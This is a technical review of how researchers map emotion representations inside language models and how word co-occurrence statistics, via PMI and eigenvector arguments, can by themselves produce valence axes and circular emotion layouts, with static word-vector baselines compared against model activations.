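# Word co-occurrence and stimulus choice in studies of how language models organise emotions

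## How researchers map emotions inside a language model

A language model's emotion geometry is the pattern of distances and directions among its internal representations of different emotions. Researchers measure it by giving a model many texts about fear, joy, boredom and other states, recording the numbers the model computes while it processes each text, and comparing the numbers across emotions. In several models the map resembles one that psychologists drew decades ago. Pleasant emotions lie on one side and unpleasant ones on the other, agitated states are separated from quiet ones, and near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared" almost coincide. The usual point of reference is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) mapped 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Hollowell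 (2026) repeated the measurement on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with public weights, in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*.

The resemblance has more than one possible explanation. Words for similar emotions appear in similar sentences, so part of the map may reflect the statistics of word use. Researchers also choose which emotion words to include, what the texts contain and which human ratings to compare against, and each choice can skew the result. To judge how much each factor contributes, a reader needs to know fairly exactly how the measurement works.

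### The psychology behind the map

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. In the philosophical paper *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) calls it the "hedonic tone" along which pains, moods, tastes and aesthetic pleasures all vary. Arousal is how activated or calm the state is. Panic and excitement have opposite valence but are both high in arousal, while gloom and contentment also differ in valence but are both low in arousal.

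The circumplex model, which the psychologist James Russell set out in 1980, arranges emotions in a circle on two axes, valence and arousal. Hollowell traces the idea to Charles Osgood's studies of the 1950s, which found that evaluation and activity were among the main factors organising people's judgements of what words mean. Basic-emotion theories instead propose a small set of distinct, fundamental categories. Paul Ekman's list has six: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, surprise and disgust. Appraisal theories explain which emotion follows an event by how the person evaluates it, for example who they think caused it and whether anyone can control it.

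Psychologists have not settled on one account of human emotion. Lisa Feldman Barrett has disputed whether two axes, valence and arousal, are enough to describe emotional experience, as have Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner. So a model whose map shows these two axes matches one prominent account of human emotion, but not necessarily human emotion itself.

### Activations and fixed word vectors

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up a fixed list of numbers in an embedding table. A stack of layers then revises those numbers, and each layer can take the surrounding tokens into account. The numbers the model computes at a given layer for a particular text are called its activations. Researchers usually read them from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Gemma 2 27B has 46 layers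 and 4,608 numbers per token at each layer.

Those 4,608 numbers can serve as the coordinates of a point, or of an arrow from the origin, and this is what licenses talk of distance and direction. The common yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine of the angle between two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In Gemma, Hollowell finds a cosine of 0.987 between the vectors for "afraid" and "scared".

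A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that represents a word. A learning algorithm derives it from co-occurrence, meaning how often words appear near each other or near the same other words in a body of text. Well-known sets include Word2Vec and GloVe. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses a GloVe set as a baseline, with 300 numbers for each of 400,000 words, learned from six billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire. The word "mad" has the same vector in "mad at his brother" and "mad about jazz", but an activation for "mad" would differ between the two phrases once the layers had processed the neighbouring words. A model's own embedding table is also static, because the lookup ignores context, so it is a convenient baseline for testing what the layers contribute.

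### From 171 words to 171 vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues used a list of 171 English emotion words, ranging from standard examples such as "happy", "angry" and "afraid" to "stubborn", "sleepy", "worn out" and "at ease". They paired each word with 100 topics, mostly domestic or workplace situations, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence, a tenant receiving an eviction notice, or a musician hearing someone else perform their song. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve stories of about a paragraph each for every pair, which produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

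The angry and calm stories start from the same hundred premises, so a difference between their averages cannot arise merely because one set was about evictions and the other about gardens.

Under the prompt, stories could not use the emotion word or its direct synonyms and had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In a published "nervous" story, a player paces outside the coach's office with sweaty palms and a hammering heart. In a "calm" one, a man breathes evenly and types at his usual pace. The stories still contain words that normally occur with the emotion word, so it is unclear how far the ban removes lexical cues. The team read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to confirm that they conveyed the intended feeling.

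They then ran the stories back through Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recorded the residual stream. For each story they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th onward, because they expected the emotion to be apparent by then. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.

The emotion vector itself is a subtraction. Write a(s) for the averaged activation of story s, m(e) for the mean over the 1,200 stories about emotion e, and g for the grand mean over all 171 emotions:

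m(e) = (1/1,200) × the sum of a(s) over the stories about e

g = (1/171) × [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(171)]

v(e) = m(e) − g

In some descriptions of the method, researchers subtract the mean of the other 170 emotions rather than the mean of all 171. This multiplies every vector by 171/170 but doesn't change its direction.

A toy example shows what the subtraction does. If a model had only two numbers per token, and the means were joyful (8, 6), calm (8, 2), angry (2, 6) and gloomy (2, 2), the grand mean would be (5, 4). The emotion vectors would then be (3, 2), (3, −2), (−3, 2) and (−3, −2). The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as being short English fiction. Each emotion vector is the difference between one emotion's mean and the average for the whole list, so adding or dropping emotion words changes the grand mean and every vector.

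A cleaning step comes next. The team had found that things unrelated to emotion could push activations along the raw vectors. They therefore generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about code, facts and practical tasks, under a prompt that demanded no emotional content at all and ruled out even pleasantries. They computed the principal components of the model's activations on these dialogues, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept enough of them to explain half the variance. If u(1), u(2) and so on are those directions, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

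v′(e) = v(e) − [v(e) · u(1)] u(1) − [v(e) · u(2)] u(2) − …

Cleaning removes the part of each emotion vector, such as the one for anger, lying along the directions that dominate emotionless text. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without this step. In Hollowell's study of Gemma, cleaning removed 18% of the variance among the vectors and raised the final correlation with human ratings from 0.68 to 0.72 for valence and from 0.62 to 0.67 for arousal.

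Researchers then run principal component analysis a second time, on the 171 cleaned vectors. The first component, PC1, is the direction along which the vectors spread out most. PC2 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to PC1, and PC3 is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to both. In the toy case, the squared first coordinates sum to 36 and the squared second coordinates to 16, so PC1 runs along the first coordinate and carries 36/52, or 69%, of the variance. PC2 carries the other 31%. The procedure receives no information about which emotions are pleasant, so researchers have to compare the axes with something outside the model to interpret them.

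For that comparison the team used average human ratings of emotion terms, which Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. Three hundred respondents had rated 151 terms, 45 of which are also among the 171 emotions. The team correlated the positions of these 45 emotions on PC1 with the human ratings for pleasure, and their positions on PC2 with the ratings for arousal. The other 126 emotions help determine where the axes fall but are not used to check them. The respondents rated words on their own, whereas the vectors come from stories that were supposed to leave those words out.

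### The headline result and its replication

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, PC1 explains about 27% of the variance among the emotion vectors and PC2 about 14%. One caption in the original gives 26% and 15%, but Hollowell noticed the mismatch and uses the axis labels. Across the 45 words, PC1 correlates with human valence at 0.81 and PC2 with human arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues say this coarsely reproduces the circumplex.

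The two components give only a coarse picture of how the emotions differ. The squared correlations show that the axes account for about 66% of the variation in human ratings of valence and 44% of the variation in ratings of arousal. Together, the two components hold about 41% of the variance among the vectors, so well over half of what distinguishes one emotion from another lies outside the plane. The team also found arousal in a mix of PC2 and PC3 that changed with the layer, rather than in a single component.

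They also sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. The groups were recognisable families of emotions, such as joy and excitement or anger and hostility. Researchers compare two such groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often the groupings agree on whether two items belong together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

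In this geometry, the first principal component (PC1) orders emotion concepts roughly as people order the corresponding words by pleasantness. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, states that the findings do not tell us whether language models feel anything. Williams further argues that the evidence leaves open even whether the models' internal states play the role that valence plays in a mind.

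In September 2026, Hollowell tested whether another model would give the same map. He used the base form of Gemma 2 27B, which has been through pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. He kept nearly everything else the same, including the 171 words, the 100 topics, the story prompt, the 50th-token rule, the half-variance threshold for cleaning and the 45-word benchmark. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 205,200 new ones, along with 500 neutral dialogues. He checked 300 of the stories himself and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. He used layer 31 of 46, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

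PC1 explained 26.7% of the variance and PC2 13.4%. PC1 correlated with valence at 0.72, and PC2 with arousal at 0.67. The cross-correlations were small (−0.13 between PC1 and arousal, −0.02 between PC2 and valence), so the axes are not a rotated blend of the two human scales. None of 5,000 random reshufflings of the labels matched either observed correlation. The sample was only 45 words, though, and Hollowell's 95% intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal. Claude's figures fall inside both, so the gap between 0.72 and Claude's 0.81 for valence may be noise. The gap may also reflect how the emotions are laid out. Hollowell reads the published plot for Claude as showing the most pleasant emotions in a detached clump at one end, which raises a linear correlation without improving the order of the words.

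Despite the matching number, Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated. He required each axis to hold up across emotion lists of different sizes and different depths of the network. Valence did, but arousal aligned with PC2 only from layer 27 onward, and no longer did so when he refitted the components on the 45 rated words alone. This may be partly because PC3 carries 11.6% of the variance, not far below PC2, and a modest change in the data can rotate one component into another when the two carry nearly equal variance.

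Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, followed up in October with six Gemma 2 models, covering three sizes with and without assistant training. The first principal component (PC1) explained between 26.7% and 31.9% of the variance. Its correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78, while the second component's correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. In the smallest base model, the arousal correlation was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18. Two-thirds of that model's 26 layers is 17.33, so the result depends on whether that figure is rounded down or up.

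### Three questions that often run together

Reports of emotion geometry tend to merge three questions: where the structure comes from, whether the network adds anything to the information already in the words, and whether the structure holds when the stimuli change.

There is little dispute about where this structure comes from. Sofroniew and colleagues think the parallels with human psychology probably reflect training on human-written text, which encodes how people organise emotion. Hollowell's results are consistent with this, since they come from a base model, which has learned from text but has had no training as an assistant. Such structure need not be sophisticated. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find their geometry particularly surprising, and they expected that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might uncover something similar.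 They offered the geometry as a sanity check on their vectors.

The fact that the map comes from text does not show that the network merely inherits it from word statistics. Nearly everything a pretrained network can do comes from text, including handling negation and working out who did what to whom. Static vectors can capture which words tend to appear together, such as "trembling" and "dark", but not how words combine, which a network can also learn from text. For example, the average of the static vectors is the same for "the dog frightened the man" and "the man frightened the dog" because the words are identical, while a network's activations can differ.

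Researchers need to test the network's contribution separately, by building the same emotion map from fixed vectors and seeing what is missing. In Gemma, Hollowell finds much of the valence axis already present in the embedding table, but very little of the arousal axis.

GloVe vectors and Gemma activations cannot be compared directly, because a GloVe vector has 300 coordinates and a Gemma activation has 4,608. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) instead compares the pattern of similarities within each system. The researcher calculates the similarity of every pair of items, which for 171 emotions means 14,535 pairs, and then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. Hollowell uses RSA to compare layers of Gemma with one another. Layers 27 to 34 agree with layer 31 at 0.999, and layers 0 to 11 agree with it at 0.89, which he treats as only moderate agreement. RSA scores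 of this kind cluster near the top of the scale, so 0.89 does not mean the layers are nearly identical.

However, the standard pipeline is poorly suited to showing what a network adds. It averages each emotion vector over 1,200 stories and over every token from the 50th onward. This largely removes anything that depends on how a particular sentence is constructed and keeps whatever recurs across stories, including vocabulary. If fixed word vectors reproduced the whole map, that would not show that the network is just a table of word associations, only that this map cannot distinguish the two.

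Replicating a result on another model gives almost no evidence that it would hold with different stimuli. Hollowell deliberately kept the stimulus recipe fixed, because if each model had written its own stories, he could not have separated differences in the writing from differences in the representation. As he acknowledges, his results therefore describe emotion as Claude Sonnet 4.5 renders it in fiction. The agreement between 26.7% and 27% is good evidence that the leading axis is not peculiar to Claude's network. That axis might still change with another list of emotions, another author for the stories or another set of human ratings, and the arousal axis has already proved sensitive to the length of the list.

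Many tests with new stimuli score individual texts instead of mapping emotions. For example, they measure whether the "afraid" vector responds more strongly to a frightening passage it was not built from than to a neutral one. Researchers usually summarise the results with the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three frightening passages score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 on the "afraid" vector and two neutral ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The frightening passage scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank the texts, so if every frightening passage happens to contain the word "scream", simply counting that word could give a perfect AUC. Researchers therefore use keyword-free vignettes, short scenarios that convey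 an emotion through events and behaviour without emotion words.

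## How shared word contexts can produce valence and a circle

Counts of how often words appear near one another can be enough to arrange emotions by pleasantness and, under some conditions, in a circle. Mathematics from research on static word vectors shows which patterns of word use would produce this arrangement, but whether real text has those patterns is an empirical question.

### From counts to axes

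Let P(i) be the probability that a word picked at random from a body of text is word i. Let P(i, j) be the probability that two words picked from the same short stretch of text are i and j. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P(i, j) would equal P(i) times P(j). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how far the real figure departs from that:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

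Suppose "happy" makes up one word in 1,000 and "smile" one in 2,000. By chance, they would account for one word pair in 2,000,000. If they appear together three times as often as that, their PMI is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If they appeared together half as often as chance predicts, their PMI would be −0.69, and if they appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, it would be 0.

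Doing this for every pair of words fills a square table. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg proved in 2014 that the algorithm behind Word2Vec, given enough dimensions, factorises this table, meaning that it finds a list of numbers for each word such that multiplying two lists together gives back the PMI of the pair. Practical word vectors have only a few hundred dimensions, and *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) recounts an argument by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues that the relation still holds approximately:

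w(i) · w(j) ≈ PMI(i, j)

The standard way to find such vectors is through the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list with one number per word. Multiplying the table by the list returns the same list scaled by a constant, the eigenvalue. If v1, v2 and so on are the eigenvectors, each of length 1, and λ1, λ2 and so on their eigenvalues in descending order, the vector for word i is

w(i) = [ √λ1 × v1(i), √λ2 × v2(i), … ]

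Each word's first coordinate is therefore its entry in the leading eigenvector. Keeping only the first few coordinates gives the closest approximation to the table possible with that many coordinates. To find the principal components of a group of words, such as a list of emotions, a researcher takes that group's part of the table, subtracts the average, and computes the eigenvectors of the result.

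Many pairs of words never occur together in a given body of text, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, replace the logarithm with a close substitute, 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the ratio inside the logarithm. For a ratio of 3, this gives 1.00 instead of 1.10, and it cannot fall below −2.

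### How an attribute becomes an axis

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, asked why word vectors support arithmetic such as "king" − "man" + "woman" ≈ "queen". They assumed that every word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and that each attribute affects the word's contexts independently of the others. Each attribute k has a strength s(k) between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the rate at which two words co-occur, relative to chance, is multiplied by 1 + s(k) for each attribute they share and by 1 − s(k) for each attribute on which they differ.

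They did not apply the model to emotions, but it is easy to do. Suppose the words are "joyful", "calm", "angry" and "gloomy", and that pleasantness has strength 0.5 and agitation 0.3. "Joyful" and "calm" are both pleasant but differ in agitation, so their ratio is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. The other entries in the row for "joyful" are calculated the same way.

| "Joyful" paired with | Ratio to chance | PMI |
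|---|---|---|
| "joyful" | 1.95 | 0.67 |
| "calm" | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| "angry" | 0.65 | −0.43 |
| "gloomy" | 0.35 | −1.05 |

The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per attribute, so each attribute has its own eigenvector. The pleasantness eigenvector has the same positive entry for "joyful" and "calm" and the same negative entry for "angry" and "gloomy", with an eigenvalue of 2.20. The agitation eigenvector is positive for "joyful" and "angry" and negative for "calm" and "gloomy", with an eigenvalue of 1.24. After the average is removed, the two eigenvectors account for 64% and 36% of the variance. On these two axes, "joyful" is at (0.74, 0.56), "calm" at (0.74, −0.56), "angry" at (−0.74, 0.56) and "gloomy" at (−0.74, −0.56).

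A valence axis can therefore appear in a table of word counts even when the calculation uses no emotion ratings. Valence is the first principal component (PC1) here only because I gave pleasantness the larger strength in the example. If the strengths were 0.3 for pleasantness and 0.5 for agitation, arousal would be PC1.

Korchinski and colleagues checked the model against Wikipedia, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from the logarithm of the ratios completed more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios. The model accounts for this because, without the logarithm, combinations of attributes also get eigenvectors. In the four-word example, a third axis would separate "joyful" and "gloomy" from "calm" and "angry", a contrast that matches no ordinary idea about emotion.

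The attribute axes also persist when much of the table is missing or noisy. In simulations with twelve attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the possible words, which removes more than 97% of the table, and added noise, yet the analogies still held. The analogies also held in the Wikipedia data after they removed the entries for the pairs that defined an analogy, such as "king" with "queen". An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words in the vocabulary, because every word contributes to it, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

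The independence assumption fits emotion words poorly. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant words both tend to be arousing, so valence and arousal do not vary separately across the vocabulary. Korchinski and colleagues name two further limits that also apply to emotion words. One is that some words have several senses, such as "bank" (their example) or "blue", which is also a colour. The other is that attributes can form hierarchies, and basic-emotion theories describe something like one, with "dread" and "terror" as kinds of fear.

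### Eight emotion words on a ring

Yes-or-no attributes put words at the corners of a box. To get a circle, Karkada and colleagues replaced the attributes with a position along a continuous scale, which may be open like a timeline or closed like a calendar. They assume that the ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) depends only on the distance between the two words on that scale. "March" and "May" would then co-occur, relative to chance, as often as "October" and "December". They call this property translation symmetry, because moving every word along the scale by the same amount leaves these ratios unchanged.

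On a ring of evenly spaced words, each row of such a table is the row above it shifted by one place, and tables like this always have sines and cosines as eigenvectors. The sine and cosine of each wave that fits around the ring share an eigenvalue. When similarity falls off smoothly with distance, the wave that goes round once has the largest eigenvalue after that of the constant eigenvector. Plotting that wave's cosine against its sine gives a circle.

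Eight emotion words show the arithmetic. Place them around a ring in the order "happy", "excited", "astonished", "afraid", "sad", "bored", "sleepy", "calm", and back to "happy". Let the similarity between two words be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for neighbours, 0.2 at two steps, 0.1 at three and 0.05 for opposites. The eigenvalue for the wave that goes round k times is

λ(k) = 1 + 2(0.5) cos(45°k) + 2(0.2) cos(90°k) + 2(0.1) cos(135°k) + 0.05 cos(180°k)

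For k = 1 this is 1 + 0.707 + 0 − 0.141 − 0.05 = 1.516.

| Times the wave goes round | Eigenvalue | Number of components | Share of variance without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2.650 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.516 | 2 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.650 | 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.384 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 1 | 5% |

Subtracting the average removes the constant component. The first two remaining components put each word on a circle of radius 0.62, with "happy" at (0.62, 0), "astonished" at (0, 0.62), "sad" at (−0.62, 0) and "sleepy" at (0, −0.62). This is a circumplex, and no step in producing it uses a concept of emotion. The numbers would be the same if the labels were eight points on a colour wheel. The example assumes the order of the words and the way similarity declines around the ring, which only data from real text can supply.

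The ring also does not determine the direction of the axes. Because the two leading eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular lines through the circle could be PC1 and PC2. If a small irregularity in the data turned them by 45 degrees, each would correlate at 0.71 with both valence and arousal. A perfectly even ring describes Gemma poorly, because PC1 holds about twice the variance of PC2, and the correlations of PC1 with human arousal ratings and PC2 with human valence ratings are close to zero. To produce this result, word use would have to separate emotions more strongly by valence than by arousal.

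*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also reports a circular arrangement of emotions in language models, but with valence as the dominant dimension and arousal spread over several lesser components. That circle is weaker evidence than one from principal components alone. The researchers had the model rate each emotion label for valence and arousal, fitted two axes to those ratings by regression, and plotted the emotions on the fitted axes. If the ratings form a circle, axes that fit them well will show one too.

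### How a single scale can imitate arousal

Karkada and colleagues also solved the case of an open scale, which affects how to read the second component. Suppose five words differ only in valence: "miserable", "uneasy", "indifferent", "pleased" and "ecstatic". Suppose also that similarity halves with each step along the scale, so that neighbours have a similarity of 0.5 and the two ends 0.0625. With the average removed, the components are as follows.

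| Component | Share of variance | "miserable" | "uneasy" | "indifferent" | "pleased" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 44% | −0.56 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| PC2 | 26% | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.65 | −0.18 | 0.50 |

PC1 orders the words by valence. PC2 separates the words at both extremes from those in the middle, so the words form a horseshoe when plotted on the two components. People tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, so PC2 would probably correlate with arousal ratings even though the example does not involve arousal.

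A low correlation between PC2 and valence does not rule this out. In the five-word case the correlation is exactly zero because the two halves of the horseshoe cancel, yet valence fixes every word's position on PC2. A better check is whether words of similar valence sit together, as they would on a single curve. In Gemma they do not. Hollowell finds "outraged" and "nervous" at the upper left of the plot and "depressed" and "sullen" at the lower left. At the unpleasant end, at least, the second axis reflects something besides the strength of the valence.

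### Months, years and states

Karkada and colleagues tested the months, the 365 calendar dates, the years from 1700 to 2020, and the 48 contiguous US states, but no emotions. They built their word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were within 16 words of each other, and gave nearer pairs more weight. They also examined Gemma 2 2B, the smallest Gemma 2 model, reading the activation at the end of short prompts such as "The month of the year is January". For the states, they also examined the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma.

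In both the word vectors and Gemma, the months formed a circle and the years an open curve. For the states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts for positions in two dimensions. The curve of years kinks around the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they don't follow the pattern of the others. In Gemma, the team left out the first component for the states, which mostly picked out two-token names such as "New York". Even the direction of greatest variance in a language model may therefore reflect how a name is split into tokens rather than what it means.

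In the most telling experiment for emotion research, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level of chance, so that the table held no direct information about which months go together. When they then built vectors of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. They left "May" out of this analysis because it is a verb in most text. The order was recovered from the months' co-occurrence with other words. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not.

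If emotion words behave like months, their arrangement does not depend on sentences that mention two emotions at once. It could come from "tears", "grin", "funeral" and thousands of other words whose use varies with pleasantness. Keeping emotion words out of the stories, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, would then leave most of the statistical signal in place. This is only an analogy, though, because Karkada and colleagues changed the statistics used to build their vectors, while banning words from the stories changes the texts that an already trained model processes.

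### Opposites in real text

The ring example assumes that opposites have the least in common. Real text often violates this, because people use opposite words in the same constructions. "She felt so happy when he left" and "she felt so sad when he left" differ in a single word. An algorithm that counts neighbouring words will score the two emotions as similar.

Some of this is harmless, because subtracting the average removes whatever all emotion words share, such as appearing after "felt". It becomes a problem when opposites share more with each other than with the words a quarter-turn away. Suppose the similarities around the ring were 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so that "happy" is as close to "sad" as to "excited". The two components that complete two cycles around the ring now have the largest eigenvalues, 1.10 each, and together hold 49% of the variance. In their plane, "happy" and "sad"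 have identical coordinates, as do "excited" and "bored". The circle of valence and arousal is still present, but in the third and fourth components, which hold 35% of the variance.

Measurements can help show which situation real text is closer to. In *Avoid violence, rioting, and outrage; approach celebration, delight, and strength* (2014), Westbury, Keith and colleagues built word vectors from 12.7 billion words of posts to Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. They counted the words within five places on either side of each word and normalised the counts with a version of PMI that keeps only positive values. They collected 78 emotion labels from twelve published lists of basic emotions and measured how similar each of 10,931 ordinary words was to each label.

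Across the 10,931 words, similarity to one emotion label correlated with similarity to another at 0.48 on average, so a word close to one label tended to be close to the rest. Similarity to "pleasant" correlated with human valence ratings at 0.49, but similarity to "unpleasant" did not correlate with them (0.006). Dictionary antonyms therefore need not mark opposite ends of a scale in actual use. Westbury and colleagues suspect that people use "unpleasant" for mild annoyances, such as rain or a trip to the dentist, and seldom for the worst things on the list, such as genocide.

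Combining labels worked much better. Westbury and colleagues fitted a regression to the human ratings for half of the words and tested it on the other half. Predictions from the best eight labels correlated with valence ratings at 0.60, accounting for 36% of the variation. Similarity to "strong", "joy" and "pleasure" raised the estimate, and similarity to "rage", "sadness", "bad", "weak" and "angry" lowered it. For arousal, the best eight labels reached only 0.27, accounting for about 7% of the variation. The arousal formula sensibly placed "chaos" and "panicked" among the most arousing words, but it also placed "happy" and "sad" among the ten least arousing.

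Part of the gap may come from the ratings. For 2,132 words that two separate groups of people had rated, the groups agreed at 0.81 on valence but only 0.51 on arousal. Because people agree less about arousal, we should not expect estimates from text to match arousal ratings as closely as valence ratings.

Westbury and colleagues show that the contexts of words contain information about valence, but not that valence is a leading component, because their regression picked out whatever predicted the human ratings, however small its share of the overall variance. Hollis and Westbury (2016) tested directly whether valence is a leading component in *The principals of meaning*. They ran principal component analysis on 12,344 words, using 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors that Google had trained on news articles, and compared the components with human ratings and with properties such as word length.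 They labelled a component with a property only if each was the other's strongest correlate.

| Component | Label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | word frequency | 0.42 |
| PC2 | concreteness | 0.64 |
| PC4 | specificity of meaning | 0.43 |
| PC5 | valence | 0.50 |
| PC7 | dominance (being in control) | 0.38 |

Words such as "splendid", "magnificent" and "vibrant" lay at one end of PC5, while "harmful" and several anatomical terms lay at the other. No component was labelled arousal. Among the first eight components, arousal correlated most strongly with PC2, at 0.27, but PC2's correlation with concreteness was more than twice as strong. Frequency and concreteness rank ahead of valence in Hollis and Westbury's table, although they conclude that the vectors organise meaning mainly by affect.

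The low rank of valence is consistent with the theory. In the model of Korchinski and colleagues, the attributes with the strongest effect on context come first, and words in a general vocabulary differ in many ways unrelated to feeling. A list of only emotion words removes much of that variation, since nearly all of them are abstract and describe states of a person. Valence can then move up to PC1 without a change in the underlying word statistics. How evenly the list covers pleasant and unpleasant states also matters, because the ring calculation assumes even spacing.

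The failure to find an arousal component is harder to attribute to the vocabulary, because Westbury and colleagues also struggled to predict arousal when they could choose the best labels for the purpose. In both studies, word contexts carry a fairly robust signal of valence and a faint signal of arousal. Hollowell finds the same imbalance in the embedding tables of all six Gemma models he examined.

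### From word vectors to activations

The proofs concern vectors for single words, whereas an emotion vector in the standard method is an average over stories. The two connect if one imagines, as a limiting case, a network that leaves every token's static vector unchanged. Write f(e, w) for the share of words in the stories about emotion e that are word w, f̄(w) for the average of that share over all the emotions, and x(w) for the static vector of w. Then

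v(e) = the sum over all words w of [ f(e, w) − f̄(w) ] × x(w)

The emotion vector is a weighted sum of word vectors. Words more common in that emotion's stories than in the others get positive weights, and less common words get negative weights. The emotion word itself gets zero weight if the stories never use it. If frightened characters tremble and contented ones hum, the vectors for "tremble" and "hum" separate fear from contentment. An axis like valence can then appear, as long as the static vectors of such words already separate by pleasantness.

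A real network does more than reproduce word statistics. In the Wikipedia vectors, "May" lies away from the circle of months because it is also a verb. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word alone, this distortion remained through all the layers, but it faded over the layers when the word was in a sentence about months. Gemma had learned both the word statistics that give the circle its shape and how to use context to correct the position of "May". A language model's emotion geometry could likewise reflect both word statistics and the use of context, and a correlation between PC1 and human valence is compatible with any mixture of the two.

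## How much of the map fixed word vectors reproduce

To find out what a network adds to an emotion map, a researcher can repeat the analysis on the same stories with static word vectors in place of the network's activations. Any structure that remains cannot depend on the model's processing of context. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz of Florida Atlantic University did this with word vectors independent of the language model under study, and measured how well they distinguish emotions. Hollowell used Gemma's own embedding table and measured how much of the circumplex it reproduced.

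### Telling twelve emotions apart

Barenholtz used a replication corpus by Foluso Ogunlana in place of Anthropic's unreleased stories. Ogunlana gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the original prompt, which bans naming the emotion, for 12 emotions and 100 topics. Of the 1,300 generated texts, which included neutral dialogues for the cleaning step, 493 were removed, almost all because they named an emotion. That left 709 stories, between 41 and 91 per emotion, and 98 dialogues.

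Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec or a similar set called fastText. He then built and cleaned a direction for each emotion in the standard way. He left 25 of the topics out of this step and tested the directions on the 188 stories about those topics, so a shared topic could not explain a direction's success.

He also built directions without using any stories. For each emotion, he took the fixed vector of its label, subtracted the average vector of the other eleven labels, and cleaned the result in the same way. These directions don't reflect how any particular author writes about an emotion.

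In the table, the AUC compares stories about one emotion with stories about the other eleven, and accuracy is the share of stories that score highest on the right emotion.

| Vectors | AUC, directions from stories | Accuracy, directions from stories | AUC, directions from labels | Accuracy, directions from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 41.5% | 0.752 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 48.4% | 0.779 | 33.0% |
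| fastText | 0.876 | 51.1% | 0.802 | 31.4% |
| Uniform guess | 0.500 | 8.3% | 0.500 | 8.3% |

Always naming the most common emotion in the test set would give 11.2% accuracy, so every entry is well above both kinds of guessing. The label directions gain about three quarters as much AUC over guessing as the story directions do. With GloVe, for example, the gains are 0.252 and 0.338. For accuracy, the label directions' gain is a little over half that of the story directions.

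Fixed word vectors for the emotion labels reproduce the map well because banning a label from a story leaves in the words that usually appear near it. Barenholtz points to the example story for "desperate" that Sofroniew and colleagues published, about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it contains many words that tend to appear near it.

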